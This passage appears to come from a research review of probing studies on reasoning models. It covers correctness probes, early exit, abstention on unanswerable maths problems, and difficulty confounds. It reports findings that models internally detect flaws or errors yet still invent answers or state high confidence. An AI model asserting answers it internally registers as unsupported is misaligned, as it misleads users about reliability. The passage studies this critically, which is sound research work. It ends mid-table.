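Five of the six models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion. Only QwQ-32B was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 for every probe on new problems from the dataset it was trained on, and above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME. Their transfer results, however, show 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the logic puzzles. The AIME figure is based on 104 answers to 25 problems, because they discarded solutions that exceeded the length limit.

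The probes' scores were mostly well calibrated, but less so than the text of the paper claims. The text reports an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1, which is true on GSM8K, where the values range from 0.01 to 0.05. But on AIME, the ECE was 0.14 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 0.13 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and on MATH it was 0.13 for QwQ-32B.

The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K shows that high accuracy can be misleading. It classified 83% of answers correctly and recognised 99% of the right ones, but its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers, was only 0.49. This implies an F1 below 0.1 for wrong answers, so the probe caught almost none of them at the cut-off used.

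Zhang and colleagues tested whether the probes generalize by applying each one to the other datasets. The table gives AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on GSM8K performed almost as well on MATH but close to chance on logic puzzles. On AIME, the transferred probes still ranked answers fairly well, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose to between 0.25 and 0.31. A likely cause is that AIME is harder. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about one in eight intermediate answers on the AIME test was right, compared with 71% in the GSM8K training data. A probe fitted to easy problems would score AIME answers too high, and a threshold chosen on those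 problems would accept too many wrong answers.

Probes trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.55 for QwQ-32B, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the five distilled models. A result from one model isn't enough evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference. The transfer tables also mistakenly repeat the same within-dataset scores (0.82, 0.84 and 0.67) for all six models.

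### Predicting an answer before it appears

Zhang and colleagues also probed earlier paragraphs of each chunk, labelling each paragraph by whether the upcoming answer was right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10% lower halfway through, and 5% lower near the end. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. Accuracy is a weak measure here because calling every answer right could score about as well. The AUROC also rose as the answer approached, which is better evidence of a signal.

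A probe at the start of a chunk could succeed by detecting the quality of an answer the model has already written, rather than by foresight. The model produced six or seven answers per MATH problem on average, so most chunks follow an earlier answer to the same problem. If that answer was right, a chunk that checks it will usually end in the same right answer. The experiment pooled first attempts with later checks, so it cannot separate these two explanations. Question difficulty could also help the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early hidden states add little information beyond difficulty when comparing different questions, but still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

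### An early-exit decision

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. At the end of each chunk, their method stops the reasoning and returns the current answer if the probe's score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the model continues. If no score exceeds the threshold, the method returns the model's final answer.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, illustrate what such a rule has to decide. They asked Qwen3-32B for Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The right answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and they interrupted it at fixed points to ask for a provisional answer. The last column adds made-up probe scores.

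| Tokens of reasoning | Provisional answer | Probe score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 112 | 0.20 |
| 384 | 119 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 109 | 0.88 |
| 768 | 109 | 0.93 |
| 1,024 | 109 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the rule rejects the intermediate answers 112 and 119 and stops at 512 tokens, saving 548 tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.90 delays the stop to 768 tokens and reduces the saving to 292. If the probe had scored 119 at 0.86, the rule would have stopped there under the lower threshold and returned a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected.

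R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 88.6% of MATH problems with full reasoning. Stopping once the probe's score reached 0.85 cut tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens and kept accuracy at 88.6%. Zhang and colleagues also tested stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. With similar token use, the model solved about 82.5% of problems under the fixed rule and 87.4% with a probe threshold of 0.8. The probe's scores therefore helped identify problems on which the model could safely stop early.

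A saving of this size is possible without access to hidden states. Dong and colleagues compared a learned rule, which used features of the provisional answers, with a plain limit on tokens. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens and the plain limit 20.5%. The learned rule had a clear advantage on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, where it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more. But its settings did not carry over reliably between benchmarks. Stopping policies calibrated on one benchmark and used on another lost more correct answers than permitted in 18 of 44 cases.

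### Checking too much and asserting a wrong answer

The early-exit result concerns a model that keeps reasoning after it has reached a right answer, whereas a hallucinating model stops and asserts a wrong one. The argument that models ignore what they know when they hallucinate needs evidence that wrong final answers get low scores and that the model could decline to give them. The exit rule doesn't test this, because it stops the model only when an answer scores high. When every answer scores low, the model runs to the end and gives its last answer anyway. In the reported results, early exit at best matched the accuracy of full reasoning.

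A test of abstention would need a second threshold, below which the model gives up. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier method, Conformal Thinking, that calibrates one threshold for stopping with confidence and another for abandoning a question the model is unlikely to solve. An answer that has stopped changing would not be enough to justify stopping with confidence. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which tests whether a model's decision survives small changes to its activations, warns that early exit may preserve an incorrect answer.

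Training could also explain extra checking, even if a model fully uses what it knows about its own correctness. If the reward depends only on the final answer, extra tokens don't reduce it. A model that is 90% sure can still benefit from another check, provided that checks correct more errors than they introduce. The extra tokens are wasteful only for whoever pays for them. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was not trained with such a reward, but it may have learned to recheck from the repeated checks in DeepSeek-R1's traces.

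Detecting a likely error does not give the model a way to correct it. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, used a probe to decide when a model should question its own reasoning, and found that the interventions were as likely to make correct solutions wrong as to fix wrong ones. The model could abstain instead, but this depends on the probe recognising wrong answers to problems it was not trained on.

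### Hidden states as verifiers

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, gave Zhang and colleagues' method a harder test of this kind. They trained probes for six reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, on 10,000 questions from ten datasets, then tested the probes on six other datasets covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.598 and their mean ECE was 0.197. The models' stated confidence ranked answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.603. A classifier that read only the written trace reached 0.672, slightly above the 0.659 of the best method based on hidden states.

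The test limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, which is short for these models, and used the confidence from the first chunk that passed a threshold. Both choices may have reduced the probe's performance. But the text classifier used the same shortened outputs, so much of the available signal was in the text, as it was in the wording of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia questions.

Hidden states matter more in comparisons between attempts at the same question. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a verifier with about 2 million parameters on hidden states from Qwen3 models, mostly with their long reasoning mode turned off. The verifier picked the best of eight solutions, and in 15 of 16 settings it matched or outperformed a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters. Given text instead of hidden states, the small verifier had an AUROC within each problem of only 0.519, close to guessing.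 The two studies may be compatible, since written text can show which kinds of question a model tends to fail, while hidden states may add more when comparing attempts at one question.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, used the same idea with long reasoning. They trained a small network on hidden states at paragraph ends, labeling every paragraph correct or incorrect according to its trace's final answer. For each test question, they sampled 64 traces and chose the final answer by vote. They weighted the votes equally, by a score from the hidden states, or by a score from a process reward model, a separate 7-billion-parameter language model trained to grade written solutions step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME, HMMT (another mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

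| Model and test | Equal votes | Reward model | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA | 68.1 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 67.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 |

The gains were largest on HMMT, whose earlier problems supplied the training data, and small on science questions. On AIME, which has 30 problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by 3.3 points over four runs, which is only four more correct answers out of 120. The network ranked right traces above wrong ones for the same question more often than token confidence did, even when it saw only the early steps. This supports the second condition better than Zhang and colleagues' main scores do, because those scores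 compare answers across problems of different difficulty.

In Li and Zhu's experiments, the same larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, still outperformed the hidden-state verifier on harder mathematics, especially AIME. It may do better there because it has mathematical knowledge that the model being checked lacks, which a probe on that model can't supply.

### Does long reasoning training create the signal?

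Zhang and colleagues suggest that models acquire the signal, or strengthen it, when they learn to write long chains of thought. Their evidence is that, on MATH, a probe on the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had lower classification scores and a higher calibration error than a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model from the same family.

The comparison involves one pair of models, and the probes used hidden states from different kinds of text. The chat model wrote one short solution per problem, which gave one labelled hidden state, while the distilled model wrote long traces with several labelled answers each. Zhang and colleagues also tested the distilled model on its final answers alone, which made the targets more alike, but the text leading up to them still differed. If a model has worked through a problem three times and got the same result, its text contains evidence for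 the answer that a single short solution lacks. Giving both models the same traces would separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

Other work finds a strong signal in a model not trained for long reasoning. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, trained decision trees on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B as it generated ordinary short solutions. They combined the scores from five layers and the last 16 tokens. The AUROC was 0.86 on GSM8K and 0.88 on a 500-problem subset of MATH, slightly above the 0.82 and 0.84 in the table for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.88 on GSM8K, and 0.79 and 0.90 on MATH.

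These scores are not strictly comparable with Zhang and colleagues', because the classifiers, tokens and samples differ. Piotrowski and colleagues found that changing only how they sampled solutions could move the AUROC on GSM8K from about 0.74 to 0.91. Still, a score this high for a model without long reasoning training makes it unlikely that the signal first appears with such training. Orgad and colleagues' results on mathematics also support this conclusion.

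Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, propose that reinforcement learning makes right and wrong reasoning more separable than imitation does. Their verifier subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, then ranks solutions by how close this difference is to the average for past correct solutions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, a vote among the 16 best-ranked of 64 solutions solved 70.0% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 56.7% for a vote among all 64. Two models trained by imitation gained little or nothing from ranking their own solutions this way. The researchers reason that imitation training uses only correct reasoning, while reinforcement learning contrasts successes with failures.

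The models in this comparison also differ in size and origin, and on a 30-problem test, each problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found strong signals in all five of their distilled models on mathematics, so models trained by imitation can encode whether an answer is correct even where a simple distance measure fails to detect it. Their study included one model trained with reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B, but didn't test a version from before that training, so it can't show how the training affected the signal.

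## Unanswerable mathematics problems that models answer anyway

Some mathematics problems lack a condition needed to solve them, so any answer is unsupported and a model should decline to give one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave such problems to five reasoning models. They conclude that the models detect the flaw internally but still fail to abstain. This applies the argument from ignored knowledge to a faulty question instead of a missing fact.

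### Three responses to a faulty problem

The problems came from SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), a dataset that Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) built for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* to study how reinforcement learning makes models refuse less often and how to restore refusals. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems in one of five ways: deleting a key fact, making a key fact vague, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about an object the problem never mentions, or removing the question. For example, one original concerns subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015, while its rewrite mentions only "some positive integers".

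Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged 86.9% correct, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52). Roughly one in eight unchecked problems may therefore have the wrong label. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 SUM problems for their analysis, but they tested their remedy on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems that people had verified.

The prompt told the models to add no assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information. One problem asked for the value of

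$$[(1 \otimes 2) \otimes 3] - [1 \otimes (2 \otimes 3)]$$

and explained only that ⊗ combines two nonzero numbers. If ⊗ means multiplication, the value is 0. If it means division, the value is −4/3.

In one response, the model wrote that it didn't know what ⊗ does and abstained. In another, it wrote that the problem might lack enough information, then asked whether the operation was associative, and continued like this without reaching a conclusion. Liu and colleagues call endless reasoning "cognitive fixation" and define it as reaching 10,000 tokens without an answer. The remaining outcome is an invented answer. On a problem about buying an appliance, a model added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem didn't mention, and answered 6.

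On the verified problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9%, invented an answer to 27.8% and ran out of tokens on 55.3%. All five models ran out of tokens more often than they invented an answer. A model that never answers hasn't asserted anything false, so most of these failures resemble the needless rechecking of right answers more than hallucination. The pattern reversed on UMWP, a set of easier word problems, where R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented answers to 53.3% and ran out of tokens on 16.0%.

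### Interrupting the reasoning

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces to test whether the models had detected the flaw. They stopped endless traces at each "wait" and traces with invented answers at each paragraph break, then prompted the model for an immediate final answer. The model could produce "I don't know" at a stopping point in more than half of the endless traces and a notable share of the others. They also prompted the model at these points to explain why the question was unanswerable, and a high percentage of the explanations matched a reference explanation by GPT-4o.

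Asking a model to explain why a problem is unanswerable tells it that the problem is unanswerable. If the model then finds the flaw, this shows that it can find flaws when told one exists, but not that it had noticed this one earlier.

Requesting an immediate answer avoids this difficulty, but a long trace has many stopping points, and the measure appears to count a question if the model abstains at any of them. If each stop had an independent 5% chance of producing "I don't know", 64% of traces with twenty stops would contain at least one. Liu and colleagues did find that models produced "I don't know" at fewer stops in failed traces than in successful ones, and with less confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

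Interrupting the model on answerable problems would show how often it abstains without cause. One variant of the remedy described below gives indirect evidence. It intervened as soon as an interrupted model answered "I don't know", which lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on answerable problems from 61.9% to 58.1%. The model therefore abstains on some answerable problems when interrupted, though apparently not often enough to make the interrupted answers useless.

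### Probing the trace

The second kind of evidence comes from probes that Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems. These read attention outputs, the vectors that a layer's attention heads add to the hidden state. With *x<sub>t</sub>* as the attention output at token *t* and θ as the probe's weights, the score after *T* tokens is an average over the trace so far:

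$$P_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(\theta \cdot x_t)$$

A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the problem is unanswerable. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning progressed, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end. On the verified problems, the AUROC over the whole trace ranged from 0.879 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 0.936 for Qwen3-14B.

These figures combine problems on which the model abstained with problems on which it failed, and only the failures can show that a model erred knowingly. The published numbers allow a check. An AUROC is an average over the unanswerable problems, each of which contributes the share of answerable problems that it outscores. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable problems. Even if the probe ranked all of those perfectly, its AUROC on the failures alone would have to be at least

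$$\frac{0.879 - 0.169}{0.831} \approx 0.85$$

The same bound lies between 0.85 and 0.89 for all five models, so the signal was present in the failures too.

The signal is present before the model starts reasoning, which is evidence that a probe on the trace doesn't simply detect doubts the model has written down. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) probed R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at the last token of the prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.871 on SUM, compared with 0.912 for Liu and colleagues' probe on the full trace. The problems' vocabulary doesn't explain the signal. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.24, well below chance, probably because the closest match to each problem in the training data was often its twin with the opposite label.

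### Monitoring and prompting

Liu and colleagues used the probe to monitor the model's reasoning without retraining the model. Their method checks the probe's score at the end of each segment of reasoning. On SUM, if the score exceeds 0.6, the method inserts a warning that the question may lack sufficient information, with an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything unspecified. The method also cuts the reasoning short. The table gives percentages on the verified SUM problems before and after adding the monitor.

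| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Ran out of tokens | Right on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 27.8 → 15.7 | 55.3 → 23.4 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 25.0 → 14.8 | 53.9 → 11.3 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 25.0 → 15.9 | 38.0 → 9.9 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 16.6 → 12.4 | 36.3 → 12.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
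| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 17.9 → 9.5 | 27.8 → 12.3 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

Abstention rose sharply with little loss of accuracy, but it mostly replaced endless reasoning rather than invented answers. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention rose by 44 points, while invented answers fell by only 12 points.

When Liu and colleagues tested the early stop without the warning, every model invented answers on SUM more often, with the rate for Qwen3-8B rising from 16.6% to 30.3%. Models forced to answer often made something up, although the probe had just marked the problem as unanswerable. In a related test, the researchers asked for an answer when the monitor fired. R1-Distill-Llama-8B replied "I don't know" in 30.1% of cases before reading the warning and 78.1% after.

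The probe had therefore picked up information that the models' answers didn't reflect. It is less clear that the warning led the models to use knowledge they already had, because the warning itself suggests that something is missing. Giving the same warning at random moments, or on every problem, would show how much of the effect depends on the probe.

Kamiński and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four newer models. A gate that replaced the answer with an abstention when a probe fired produced more correct behaviour than the unmodified models, but did 5 to 9 points worse than a simple instruction to abstain. They had trained each gate on different kinds of question from those it judged, and its threshold transferred poorly. In the two models they examined more closely, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of mathematics items and on none from a reading-comprehension dataset. Liu and colleagues'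 monitor had the advantage of being trained on SUM itself.

### A weak signal or an ignored one

The models might have a clear internal signal that a problem is flawed and not act on it, or they might have only a weak signal, and their outputs would look the same in either case. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to a problem being flawed, and would solve it 70% of the time if it is sound. Answering is then the right response with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and abstaining with probability 0.30. Answering would be the better choice even if a grader gave full credit for a justified abstention.

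The lower confidence of "I don't know" in failed traces fits this account, and Liu and colleagues describe the internal tendency to abstain as generally too weak to interrupt the reasoning. Their probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but it averages over a whole trace, and the model may have no mechanism for doing the same.

Written reasoning offers a stricter test of whether a model has detected a flaw in the question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to mark whether each trace explicitly recognised that something was missing. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces did so on 45.3% of faulty questions, and the model abstained on 18.6%. In a manual check of 200 abstentions, every trace had recognised the problem. The model therefore answered despite recognising the flaw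 in its trace on about 27% of the questions, and never mentioned the flaw on about 55%. By this measure, the trace had recognised the flaw in only a third of the cases where the model failed to abstain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the share was about 40%.

When models notice the flaw, they tend to do so early. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, marked the sentences that discussed missing information and found that models needed at most about 25% of their reasoning to identify it, which usually left time to act on it. They also compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions from six families and found that the reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to their success on answerable questions. They attribute this to reasoning training, but that training was not always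 reinforcement learning. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which they compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a distilled model.

### The 2023 result on unanswerable questions

The gap between internal signals and answers appeared before open reasoning models did. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three instruction-tuned models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. With an ordinary prompt, Flan-T5-xxl, Google's 11-billion-parameter model, detected few of the unanswerable questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 5.7 on questions that people had typed into Google. Adding a hint that some questions might be unanswerable raised the score to 85.6.

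Probes on the last layer had F1 scores of 75 to 90 even without the hint, and adding the hint rarely changed the scores much. The hint therefore changed how the models used the information far more than it changed the information itself. This is close to what the argument from ignored knowledge predicts, although the hint changed the instructions, not a reward.

Reasoning models are a harder case. Liu and colleagues' prompt already contained such a hint, yet four of the five models still failed on most of the SUM problems. The task may explain part of the difference, since checking whether a passage contains an answer is usually easier than checking whether a competition problem has enough conditions.

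Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the signal. They removed the information that a linear probe could decode from Flan-UL2's first generated token, and the model's F1 for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, steered two newer chat models both toward and away from abstaining. Adding their "unanswerable" direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to answer when the passage was insufficient. They had selected the direction for its effect on abstention, which makes this result less surprising. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on activations, so their probes show only that the information is decodable.

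### How far the probes transfer

If models had a general internal signal for being unable to answer, a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question should also detect other kinds. Kamiński and colleagues tested this on six open models with three kinds of question: mathematics problems with missing information, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that nobody knows the answer to, such as whether humans invented or discovered mathematics.

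Probes transferred well between the two mathematics datasets, SUM and UMWP (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97), and between the two passage datasets (0.77 to 0.90). Transfer between mathematics and passages varied widely with the model and layer. A probe trained on SelfAware, a set of questions nobody can answer, had an AUROC of about 0.995 on new questions from the same set but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM.

The high score on SelfAware is partly an artefact of the dataset, whose unanswerable questions come from a different source than its answerable ones. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.94, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports 0.87 for a similar text-only classifier. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They therefore leave open whether models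 represent unknowable facts and missing information separately.

Even passage probes depend on how they are trained. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version on unanswerable questions with their passages and another on the same questions with the passages deleted. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a reading-comprehension dataset, deletion lowered the AUROC on new questions from 0.947 to 0.923, a loss in ranking that adjusting the threshold afterwards cannot repair.

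These limits matter for factual hallucination because whether a problem has a solution is the same for every model, while whether a model knows a particular birthday depends on the model. A signal that ⊗ is undefined is reason enough to decline that problem, but the model may not have a comparable signal when a question has an answer it never learned. For this reason, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* separates whether a question is answerable from whether the model knows the answer. It finds that the likelihood of a model's answer is a poor indicator of whether the question is answerable.

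### Fine-tuning that removes "I don't know"

Liu and colleagues examined only finished models. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further, using imitation training on question-answer pairs without reinforcement learning. The pairs came from HotpotQA, whose factual questions require combining several facts. After this training, the model was much worse at admitting ignorance.

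Shi and colleagues then tested whether hidden states still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on FalseQA, a benchmark of questions with false premises. Refit probes had a high AUROC at every layer. Frozen probes, fitted before the fine-tuning, also kept a high AUROC, so the signal had changed little. Training for 60 steps on examples that included "I don't know" restored much of the lost behaviour. They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the expression of self-knowledge but not self-knowledge itself.

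Their repair partly supports this. They identified neurons that mattered for admitting ignorance but less for the new task, reset them to their earlier weights, and added a correction to fit them to the rest of the network. Across five benchmarks of unanswerable questions, the average F1 score rose from about 52 to 72.8, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed. Resetting random neurons with the same correction still raised the score to 65.4. Much of the recovery therefore didn't depend on which neurons were reset.

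The probes are weaker evidence for self-knowledge than the conclusion suggests. FalseQA labels describe the question rather than what Llama knows, and a false premise may be partly visible in the wording. A model would keep that information through almost any fine-tuning that left it able to read English. The quick recovery is similarly ambiguous, because 60 steps might be enough to teach a model to decline questions of a recognisable type.

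Even so, the experiment shows that a model can stop saying "I don't know" without any reward for guessing, just from training on examples that always supply an answer. The experiment also compares frozen and refit probes, as the fourth condition requires, but for supervised fine-tuning instead of reasoning RL.

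## Whether a probe reads the model's error or the problem's difficulty

Models make more errors on hard problems, so a probe can reach a high AUROC just by detecting which problems are hard. Most probing studies compare answers to different questions, so difficulty could explain much of what they find.

### Comparing answers to the same question

In a made-up example, a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard problem in one of ten. A probe that detects only which problem the model is attempting scores every attempt at the easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1.

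Ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 81 pairs, the right answer is to the easy problem and the wrong one is to the hard problem, so the probe orders them correctly. In one pair, the right answer is to the hard problem and the wrong one is to the easy problem, so the probe orders them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs each come from a single problem, so they tie and count half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the probe has no information about which attempt at the easy problem failed.

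The 18 ties are exactly the pairs of answers to the same problem. On those pairs alone the AUROC is 0.5, as it is for any score that depends only on the question. A probe that scores above 0.5 on them uses information about the particular attempt.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

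Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the example it is 0.18, and the AUROC between problems is 81/82, or 0.99. If a study uses one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high pooled score can't show that the probe distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones on the same problem.

Bulut also tested how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, scoring each of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the share of other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. This score used no hidden states, yet its AUROC was 0.873, well within the range published for probes. Bulut then rebuilt a published probe of the first tokens of reasoning as closely as possible. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. Bulut acknowledges that later hidden states may carry more signal, and Liang, Huang and colleagues did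 find a same-question signal in long traces.

Hidden states contain information about difficulty before any reasoning begins. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed these states at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted success on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The signal reflected how difficult problems were for the particular model, and it predicted failures better than difficulty scores based on human students did.

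This early signal weakened with longer reasoning. As OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of problems it solved by majority vote rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76, so some of the information may have remained in a form that a linear probe detects poorly.

A model could use this kind of signal to decline problems it usually fails. But the signal wouldn't show that a particular answer is wrong, and much of the argument from ignored knowledge depends on that stronger claim.

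### Confident solutions with a high error score

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that models detect their own reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in the result. They had nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solve MATH problems step by step. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the last token of each solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. They fitted each probe on 100 problems and tested five of the nine on 200 others.

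For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five samples and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In one example, the model had to calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 litres each per day. It worked out 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe put the chance of error at 0.93.

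That model gave by far the best result on new problems. The other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on the separate test. The 72-billion-parameter model's AUROC of 0.98 comes from cross-validation alone. This model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the 512-token limit cut its solutions short. If so, its probe may partly detect unfinished solutions. Probes trained on MATH scored close to chance, at 0.54 to 0.55, on commonsense questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark.

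Yuan and colleagues compared two classifiers on the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B. A probe of the hidden state at the end of the step had an AUROC of 0.79, and a classifier based on word frequencies in the step's text had 0.59. They attribute the difference to information that the model conceals. However, the hidden state also reflects the problem, which the text classifier never saw, so the problem's difficulty could account for the difference. They report the same probe AUROC, 0.787, for a sample of 89 and a sample of 200, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.84 for the smaller sample.

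The main scores use one solution per problem, so λ is zero. As a control, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and, for problems with both right and wrong solutions, compared the probe's error scores on the two groups of solutions. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. The last column converts *d* to an AUROC of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, assuming the scores are roughly normal with equal spread.

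| Model | Mixed problems | Error score, right | Error score, wrong | *d* | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | not reported | not reported | −0.30 | 0.42 |

Three of the instruction-tuned models show a moderate same-question signal, far below the headline figure of 0.95. Qwen2.5-14B shows almost none, but the paper's text leaves it out by giving the range of *d* as 0.55 to 0.83.

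The only reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, showed no significant effect (*p* = 0.447). The sign of *d* suggests that its wrong solutions got slightly lower error scores than its right ones, but 14 problems are too few to rule out a moderate signal. The model's AUROC of 0.85 across problems may therefore reflect difficulty. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a distilled model, so the experiment can't show how reinforcement learning affects the gap, although Yuan and colleagues describe the model as trained that way and conclude that such training leaves the gap in place.

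### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to improve the answers of two instruction-tuned Qwen models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The starting percentages differ because the problem sets differ.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
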